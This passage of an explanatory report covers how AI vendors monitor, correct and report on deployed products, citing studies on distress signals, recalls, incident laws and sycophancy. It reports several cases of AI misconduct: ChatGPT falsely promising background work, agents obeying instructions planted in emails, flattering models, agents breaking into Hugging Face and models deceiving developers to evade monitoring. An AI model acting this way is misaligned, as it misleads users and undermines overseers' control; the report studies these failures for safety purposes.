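A vendor can fairly easily find out how many of its alerts are false, since reviewers read the alerts anyway. Finding out how many dangerous conversations its detector misses is much harder. In the example, the fast detector leaves 100 dangerous conversations among about 989,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 3,000 of those at random would most likely find none, and by the rule of three, up to 990 dangerous conversations could still be among the unflagged ones. The vendor could not tell from this check whether its detector catches 90% of dangerous conversations or only half.

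### Searching the logs

Analysts can search past conversations for problems that no classifier was built to detect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models as judges to do this. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, assess whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it, and then group the failures into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's behaviour specification.

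In one case, ChatGPT kept saying it would work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant before writing one that deleted entire rows. A classifier would be unlikely to flag either conversation until the user came back annoyed.

To check the method, Sheahan compared what the judges found in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without being told what to look for, they found differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. That makes the method credible for detecting failures that annoy people. It is much less suited to detecting flattery, because flattery tends to improve a user's mood. The man with the suspicious neighbours may be relieved that someone finally believes him, and the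 judges would then have no reason to look at his conversations.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common three kinds of distress were among its users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and it is the source of the approximate numbers in the third column.

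| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. OpenAI produced them by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asking outside clinicians to review its definitions, and estimating how much real traffic matched. It did not publish how many conversations it analysed or how often its detection system was wrong.

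Those error rates matter a great deal for something so rare. If a detector catches a share *c* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, and the true rate is *t*, the share of conversations it flags is *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*). Rearranging gives

*t* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the earlier example, the detector flags 1.089% of conversations, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But if the vendor estimates the false-alarm rate at 1.05% when it is really 1%, the formula returns 0.044%, less than half the true figure. This is why OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly. OpenAI's numbers are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

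OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in real traffic by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. These figures depend on what counts as unsatisfactory, and clinicians who rated more than 1,800 responses in a separate exercise agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

OpenAI's May 2026 update gave no new rates, and the October 2025 figures seem to be the latest it has published. It has warned that future figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and tools keep changing. A vendor that wants to know whether things are getting better should keep running the old detector alongside the new one for a while.

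None of these rates shows whether ChatGPT made anybody ill. Many people have psychotic symptoms or suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them will talk to one. Experiments are better for finding causes, and OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, accompanied a randomised trial of chatbot use.

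Clinics also have evidence that vendors lack, since they know who received a diagnosis. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of AI psychosis cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common first episodes are among the centre's other patients. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, vendors can't protect most of these users by asking about their psychiatric history, because those users don't have one yet.

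### Complaints from users

People notice many problems that automatic monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues, who found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Such incidents include outages and slowdowns, which should be easier to detect automatically than a user's gradual decline, so the share reported by people may well be higher for psychological harm.

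User complaints help a company monitor its product only if someone reads them. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the web form through which users in the EU can report harmful content to OpenAI. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst responses separately. Within two weeks they had received one reply, which did not indicate which report it was about, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

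OpenAI may have acted on the reports without replying. But the researchers had switched off the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models, so an analysis like Sheahan's would have excluded these conversations, and the form was one of the few ways left for the company to learn about them.

The man in the example is unlikely to complain, because he thinks the chatbot is the only one who understands him. His sister might report it, but only if he has shown her the chats.

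### Tests by outside researchers

Outside testers can measure what a vendor's own reviewers miss, because the testers wrote the conversations and know which ones are dangerous.

OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 that was supposed to alert parents to dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. They received no alerts. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, team member Fowler (2026) describes a supposed 13-year-old who spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. On another account, a tester wrote about needing "a plan to end it", and even an hour of such talk produced no alert.

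OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended before then. The reply appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the institute, answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

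If OpenAI is right, the tests reveal little about accounts that a parent linked a week earlier. But a parent who links an account because of a crisis that evening would still get no warning. The testers' observation about older accounts also fits a system that waits for more evidence to avoid frightening parents needlessly, although OpenAI did not give that explanation. The tests measured missed alerts but not false ones, so they can't establish whether the threshold is too high.

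On the same day, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. On average, teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. Nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, which OpenAI presented as a success. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

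Vendors could borrow the testers' method to estimate how many cases their reviewers miss, which they can't do by reading conversations at random. Staff would regularly run staged conversations through the live product without telling reviewers which ones are staged. These conversations have to be realistic, and their writers may think only of the obvious ones.

### How much monitoring vendors do

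*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the broadest study of post-release monitoring to use public evidence. It covers 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, selected from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 incidents, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases. In 77.1% of incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

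The 77.1% non-compliance figure is weak evidence that vendors weren't monitoring their products. The figure comes from a program that searched incident reports for words related to monitoring, and a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's logs. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from proven breaches of the law. The Act's monitoring duty also did not yet apply to most of these incidents, so "non-compliance" is a misleading name for the result.

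The database also leaves out problems that a company found and fixed quietly. Suppose vendors caught 10,000 problems themselves but only 24 became public, and outsiders found the other 456 in the database. The database would still show 5% internal detection, although the true share would be about 96%. The data support only the narrower finding that when an AI harm becomes public, it is nearly always because someone outside the company noticed it.

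Mumtaz and colleagues rely most on comparing incidents detected by internal monitoring with those detected in other ways. Companies had at least partially complied with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the first group (21 of 24 cases), compared with 5.3% of the second. Part of this gap is circular, because they used the way an incident was detected as evidence of whether monitoring existed. The first group is also small, and companies that monitor well probably do other things well too. The comparison therefore gives little support to the paper's suggestion that monitoring would bring other vendors up to the same level.

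Another approach is to study what companies say they do. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers. Eight explicitly offered rewards to people who find security flaws, but only six explicitly described monitoring their models' output. The other five, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were vague about it. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft described a tool for monitoring the products that other companies build with its technology. NVIDIA described watermarks that let others recognise its models' output.

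A company may monitor its products even if its framework is vague about how. OpenAI's framework was vague about monitoring outputs, but the company has described its classifiers elsewhere. The survey is therefore a better measure of what outsiders can hold developers to than of how much monitoring they do. Most developers have promised little that anyone could check.

Tracing problems across companies matters because the evidence is often scattered among them. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations may never show up at a vendor with 20,000 conversations a month. If 500 such vendors use the same model, the developer could in principle see about 100 cases a month, but only if the vendors report them or their contracts let it look for them. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that AI lacks a widely used system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries have. For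 a chatbot, a near miss might be a dangerous answer that the user ignored. Such answers are probably far more common than those that lead to harm.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and many don't expect another person to read what they write. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, partly to make the model less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but it acknowledged that some sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Someone who works with the conversations told Cox that users probably had no idea people were reading them.

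A vendor can answer the part of this objection that concerns secrecy by telling users that other people may read their chats. In the EU, it may have to. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2025 court ruling under which the company that collects the data must inform users. But telling users can also drive away some of the people monitoring is supposed to protect. A suicidal teenager who knows that a stranger may read the chat, or that it may reach a parent, could decide to say nothing.

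The argument for searching conversations for signs of distress is that a vendor whose product is used by perhaps a million suicidal people a week is responsible for its answers to them. Until OpenAI did this, it couldn't know how often ChatGPT was responding badly. If it had chosen not to search, to respect privacy, those users would have kept getting the same bad answers.

Analysing use in aggregate avoids much of the conflict between monitoring and privacy. In Sheahan's method, AI judges read conversations only from people whose settings allow it, and mainly produce a list of themes. But the judges quote conversations to support their findings, so some private text still reaches researchers. Removing names may not be enough either, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which sensitive information could be recovered from supposedly anonymous data.

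A vendor can protect privacy further by showing staff only the themes that appear in at least, say, 1,000 people's conversations. This makes it hard to identify anyone, but it would also hide a fault that had seriously harmed 40 people. Leaving out people who refuse to share their data creates another gap. Someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him is more likely than most to turn off data sharing, so the analysis may be missing the conversations that vendors most need to study.

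Aggregate analysis also can't help a particular user, which requires software or a person to respond to the individual conversation. Sidhu and colleagues recommend processing as little sensitive data as possible and recording where it goes, but they acknowledge that this can leave investigators without the logs they need after an incident. A reasonable compromise is to let software check every conversation, let people open one only when an alert is serious, and record who opened it and why. In the example, the chatbot would probably help the man most if it stopped agreeing with him and suggested that he talk to a doctor. This doesn't require anyone else to read his chats, and it does him little harm if the alert is false.

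## How products are corrected, recalled and reported on

Once monitoring finds a fault, the vendor has to change the product. The quickest corrections take minutes but often leave the underlying fault in place. More thorough ones can take weeks, during which the fault can keep harming people. The vendor also has to decide whom to tell, and the law has begun to regulate that decision.

### Six kinds of correction

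Suppose the vendor of the shopping agent launched it without the payment check, then discovers it is buying gift cards by following instructions in strangers' emails. The table lists the vendor's options, roughly from the quickest to the most drastic. The times are approximate and assume the product runs on the vendor's own servers.

| Correction | Time | Main cost | Possible new hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
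| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Very little | The agent also ignores emails it should act on, such as a warning that a free trial is ending |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | Building and tuning it; blocked harmless orders | Scammers reword their emails while staff assume the problem is solved |
| Restrict features or users | Minutes, if a switch exists | Customers lose something they paid for | A repeat order for medical supplies does not go through |
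| Roll back | Hours to a day | Improvements made since the old version | Faults that the newer version had fixed come back |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or more | Computing, staff time and new release tests | The model behaves differently in unrelated tasks |
| Withdraw the product | Minutes to switch off, longer to wind down | All of its revenue and benefits | Customers lose track of unfinished orders or move to a less safe product |

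Adding a new instruction is the quickest correction but one of the weakest, because it works only if the model follows it. Suspending a feature can be just as fast and is much more reliable, since an agent that can't place orders can't buy gift cards. But the vendor needs to have built the switch beforehand, and a broad switch does more damage than a narrow one. Stopping all purchases would also stop the medical supplies. Blocking only gift cards would avoid that, though scammers could start asking for something else.

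A rollback can go wrong even though the vendor has run the old version before. The newer version may have changed something that the old one depends on. For example, it may save cancellation deadlines in a format that the old version can't read, so the agent would miss them after a rollback. If the vendor buys its model from another company, that company may no longer offer the old model. The old version may also have the same fault, as it did when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o.

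Retraining can make the model better at recognising malicious emails, but the vendor then has to repeat all the release tests, including those the product had already passed. Anthropic's experiments showed that training on cases close to a failed test can improve the result on that test without improving much else.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of drastic corrections, both made after outside pressure. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

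Withdrawing a product can harm the people who rely on it. Some Replika users wrote that they needed their AI companions to help them manage suicidal thoughts, so a vendor that switched off such a product overnight could put them in danger. The vendor should warn users first and help them find other support, unless keeping the product running would be more dangerous.

A vendor will often need to combine a fast correction with a lasting one. Here, it could suspend gift cards today, build the payment check over the next month and then lift the suspension. Once the complaints stop, though, the vendor may stop treating the problem as urgent and never build the check. Giving every temporary correction an expiry date and a named owner would make this less likely. The vendor also has to compensate customers who have already lost money, which none of the six corrections does.

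### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has the best public records of corrections to AI products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls. Nearly all of these devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't require a new study in patients.

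*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 devices against the recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, in 182 recall events. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 44 involved a delay or loss of function.

Manufacturers began 43.4% of the AI device recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Only about 3.4% of all the AI devices had a recall in their first year, and 8.2% had one within five years. The 43.4% is inflated because many of the devices are new, so late recalls have had less time to happen. The 3.4% and 8.2% are adjusted for this, and by those estimates about two-fifths of devices recalled within five years are still first recalled in their first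 year. A vendor with limited staff should therefore monitor a new product most closely in its first year.

At the end of the study, 59.3% of the recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. A chatbot vendor can replace a model on its own servers within a day, but the maker of a hospital device may have to reach every hospital that bought it. Until it has reached them all, some doctors may still be using the faulty version.

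Lee and colleagues also looked for features linked to recall, adjusting for medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a device with reported validation has a 3% chance of recall, a similar device without reported validation has a chance of about 8%.

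In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one.

This threefold difference shrank once they allowed for other factors. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall in the first year without a study and 3.7% with one, both with very wide intervals. If the FDA's documents didn't show whether a device had been studied, its estimated recall rate was 1.39 times that of a device with a study, but the 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no effect. Ren and colleagues still count this missing information as a risk factor, because they required only an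 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1. With 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate factors, the effects of individual factors are hard to separate.

### What else could explain the recalls

The strongest factor in Ren and colleagues' model was whether the device included hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software and hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Hardware has more parts that can break. A company may also fix pure software with an update that it doesn't call a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out such updates. They also didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware, so hardware may account for part of their odds ratios.

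Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, compiled the dataset that Ren and colleagues used. Their counts can be used to calculate recall rates for each type of study.

| Clinical study reported to the FDA | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective, including randomised trials | 53 | 4 (7.5%) |
| Retrospective, using existing data | 193 | 1 (0.5%) |
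| Study of unstated design | 259 | 8 (3.1%) |
| No study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated whether there was a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices tested in prospective studies, the strongest kind, had almost the same recall rate as devices with no study. Four recalls are too few to be confident about that rate, but companies may run prospective studies mainly for riskier devices, which are more likely to need a recall however well the company tests them. Testing could therefore prevent many faults even if a simple comparison of recall rates shows little benefit.

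Neither study adjusted for how many units were in use. A rare fault will usually appear much sooner in a widely used device than in one that few hospitals have. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but 98.7% of the recalled units, which suggests that their products are much more widely used. Investors may push these companies to launch too early, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but larger sales could produce the same pattern even if publicly traded companies were as careful as others.

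A recall also depends on the manufacturer noticing the fault and being willing to act on it. Companies with good monitoring may recall more devices than careless ones, so a hospital that chose the supplier with the fewest recalls could end up with the one that does the least to look for faults. Outsiders can't easily check this, because 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either of the public safety databases that Ren and colleagues searched. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was how people used them, which affected 12 devices.

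A device that has never been recalled may still work poorly. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. If a device misses some tumours and nobody compares patients' outcomes, its manufacturer may never learn that it needs correcting.

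These studies give vendors some reason to test products on realistic cases before launch, but vendors can't use them to estimate how many recalls such testing would prevent. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar devices with similar numbers of users.

### What counts as a reportable incident

A vendor may have to report an incident to the authorities as well as correct the product. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including some used to manage critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of "frontier" models. Both laws define these as general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

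| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | The Act is in force, but the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its parameters; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Same as California |
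| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of it | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Urgent deadline | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California |
| Near misses | Not included | Only the deception category | Same as California |

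The date for SB 53 comes from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the date for the RAISE Act comes from another law firm, Davis Polk (2026). In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 73*, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, still requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But the article probably has little practical effect while the main duties for those systems are on hold.

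The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a very high threshold for catastrophic harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

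Most everyday harm from chatbots therefore falls outside the two American laws. If one user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the developer would probably not have to report the death under SB 53, because it would be neither catastrophic nor a loss of control in the usual sense. The EU definition includes deaths that a system causes indirectly, but a general-purpose chatbot may not count as a high-risk system.

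The deadlines also start at different times. Suppose a developer finds good evidence of an incident on 3 March but does not confirm it until 20 March. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final RAISE Act, seems to require a report by 6 March. In California, the deadline could be 18 March or 4 April, depending on which date counts as the discovery. New York's wording gives a company less reason to delay its investigation.

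The EU's 15-day, 10-day and two-day limits are maximums, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that companies must report without undue delay. Freshfields, another law firm, says the provider's obligations, including the duty to report, pass to a customer using a high-risk system if the provider can't be reached, for example because it hasn't answered within 24 hours. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

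### Near misses

The two American laws require developers to report one kind of event even if it harmed nobody. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 would probably require a report only if the agents' conduct met all these conditions.

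A harm-only rule would leave out most of the shopping agent's failures. In the earlier estimate, the agent obeyed 1,000 malicious emails in a year, and 300 of the resulting orders cost the user money. The other 700 were near misses with the same cause, so the vendor could have learned about the fault from any of them before a customer lost money.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much companies should have to report. Some researchers want to require companies to report all incidents and near misses, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. Others worry about the burden on companies and on the officials who must read the reports. In the agent's case, 700 separate reports would mostly repeat each other. A monthly count for each kind of fault, with a full report on one or two cases, would take much less work and still show whether the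 fault was becoming more common.

Someone would first have to decide whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The answer can matter legally, because SB 53's limit of 50 people applies to a single incident. For example, if a model acting without human oversight attacked the computers of several hospitals and 60 patients were seriously injured in total, the developer could argue that each attack was a separate incident below the limit.

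### What companies tell their investors

Other vendors can't learn much from incident reports they never see. In the EU, companies report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but the state will publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. New York will do the same from 2028.

Keeping reports secret has some advantages. A detailed report could help attackers exploit a fault that other products still have, and companies may be more candid in reports their customers won't read. But Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that publicity can improve safety. Injuries at US mines fell after mining companies had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

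Companies listed in the United States must already make public filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission that describe any risks a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether these filings cover the harm that companies' AI products have caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident and relevant passage from the filings to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. In samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, its labels agreed closely with those of a human coder.

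The researchers counted an incident as disclosed if a filing by one of the companies involved mentioned the same type of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after the harm.

| Did filings mention the type of risk? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither | 950 (50.0%) |

Company filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of technical failures, but in only 2% of harms such as disinformation and damage to the news media. These harms rarely give any one person a claim against the company, so they are less likely to cost investors money. For example, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, already mentioned that type of risk. But when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news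 sites by 60–80%, neither the previous filing nor the next one mentioned it.

Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (about 1%) led a company to add something to its filings about the technology, product or harm involved. Tesla, for example, added a mention of its Full Self-Driving feature in July 2022, after a fatal crash. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

The 1.7% understates how often companies acknowledge incidents, because it counts only securities filings. A company might describe an incident on its own website, report it to a safety regulator, or correct the product thoroughly without changing its securities filings. The study therefore doesn't show that companies ignored the other 98% of incidents.

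In other respects, the figures make the companies' disclosure look better than it is. Nearly half of the valid matches relied on just a general sentence about the risks of AI, so an incident can count as disclosed even if an investor would learn almost nothing about it. The figures also leave out companies that don't file with the Commission, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

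Companies now warn investors about more kinds of AI risk. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in their filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seldom explain in those filings what failed and why, which another vendor would need to know.

### What an incident report must preserve

SB 53 requires four things in an incident report: the date, the reason the event qualifies for reporting, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. That may be enough to alert officials, but not for another company to find the same fault in its own product.

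For its incident report to be useful, the airline whose assistant cancelled the wrong flights would need to write more than "an AI error affected some bookings in March". It would need to explain that the assistant misinterpreted "cancel Friday" and that customers then tapped "confirm" without reading the flight number on the screen. It would also need to record which version of the model was running, what instructions and permissions it had, and what had changed shortly before the trouble began.

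Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping organisational records alongside these technical ones. The airline's investigators would need to know who approved the confirmation screen, which hazards the engineers had considered, and whether anyone had objected. Without these records, they might fix the screen but not the approval process.

The airline has to save this evidence before it corrects the product. Changing an instruction or rolling back the product can make the fault impossible to reproduce, and routine deletion may remove the conversations a few weeks later. If another company supplies the model, the airline should also ask that company to keep the exact version of the model. Sidhu and colleagues also want logs that reveal later tampering.

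Incident reports need to define their dates carefully. The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The airline might suspend cancellations on 10 March, and a passenger could still turn up without a seat on 2 April. A report that gave only the first date would make the incident look more than three weeks shorter.

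Much of this information won't be available within 72 hours or even 15 days, so the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose links a short first report to later ones through a shared reference number. It also lets the company mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. The airline could first estimate that it had cancelled 200 flights by mistake, then correct the figure after checking its records. The airline should also include people who never used the assistant, such as children travelling on a parent's booking.

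The final report should also describe the correction, including any attempts that failed. If the airline first told the assistant to ask for confirmation twice and customers just tapped "confirm" both times, a hotel chain with a similar screen could skip that fix and make guests choose the booking they want to cancel from a list.

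## Why vendors put winning customers ahead of safety

A vendor can know how to find, test for and correct a hazard but still decide the work costs too much. It can also overrule its testers because users like the product, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Four causes make such decisions more likely. Customers may prefer the less safe behaviour. They usually can't tell how safe a product is before they buy it. Much of the harm falls on people other than the vendor. And a vendor that delays a launch may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

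Distinguishing these causes helps because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, publishing test results helps buyers who want a safer product, but it won't change the minds of people who enjoy the flattery.

### A safeguard that doesn't pay

Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 million of harm but cost the vendor $50 million. Engineering work accounts for $15 million of that, and the other $35 million is profit on lost sales, because some customers find the safer version annoying. The vendor bears a fifth of the harm through refunds, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Building the safeguard would therefore save the vendor $20 million and cost it $50 million, leaving it $30 million worse off.

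If *H* is the harm prevented, *s* the share of it that the vendor bears and *C* the vendor's cost, the safeguard pays only when

*s* × *H* > *C*

With these figures, the vendor builds the safeguard only if it bears more than half of the harm, even though society would gain from the safeguard at any value of *s*.

Society's gain is probably larger than the $50 million these totals suggest, because when a customer moves to a rival, the rival's profit helps offset the vendor's loss. If all the departing customers do this and the rival earns as much from them, society loses only the $15 million of work, plus whatever those customers give up by using their second choice. But their use of the rival's product can still cause harm. If a tenth of the harm comes from these customers and the rival has no such safeguard, the vendor prevents $90 million of harm instead of $100 million.

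Suppose customers bear $50 million of the harm and strangers bear the remaining $30 million. The table varies one factor at a time.

| Situation | Vendor's gain | Vendor's cost | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| Customers like the safer version just as much | $20 million | $15 million | Yes |
| Customers can see how the safeguard protects them and will pay for it | Up to $70 million | $50 million | Yes, if they pay more than $30 million |
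| The vendor bears 60% of the harm | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Every rival adds the same safeguard | $20 million | $15 million | Yes, unless customers give up on such products altogether |

In this example, removing any one cause is enough to get the safeguard built, but only because of the figures chosen. If strangers bore $70 million of the harm and customers $10 million, even perfectly informed customers would pay at most $10 million for the safeguard, and the vendor still wouldn't build it.

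The calculation also depends on the vendor knowing how much harm a safeguard would prevent. The earlier estimate for the shopping agent ranged from 11 to 8,100 victims, so a vendor could make almost any safeguard look too expensive by choosing a number near the low end.

### Customers who prefer flattery

The best evidence that customers can prefer a harmful product comes from research on sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026, *Science*) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure is probably a difference in percentage points, since the human rate was zero on one set of questions.

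That set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder quotes an example from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

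The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to test how such answers affect people. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either supported them or didn't. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

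| Effect of the sycophantic model, compared with the other one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Cheng and colleagues also found that people who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic model said they were more likely to return to it, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the model above, a vendor that makes its assistant more honest loses sales because some people have less reason to come back.

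Participants stated these intentions after only one conversation, and the researchers deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts. Each participant also used only one of the two models, so nobody had to choose between them. But in OpenAI's A/B tests, users actually came back more often to the version that flattered them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks, and also found that sycophantic AI changes how users deal with the people closest to them.

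Dan Jurafsky, who was senior author on the *Science* paper, told Stanford University (2026) that users already know that models flatter them. If so, a warning such as "this assistant may flatter you" would tell them little. It might be more useful to tell them that people became less willing to apologise after talking to a flattering model.

Some of this harm also falls on people who aren't the vendor's customers. The friend who never gets an apology, for example, can't respond by switching to another vendor.

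### Models that learn to win

A company's product can become more deceptive without anyone intending it, if the company rewards whatever wins customers and doesn't look closely at how the product does it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this process with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings: selling products, winning elections and attracting attention on social media.

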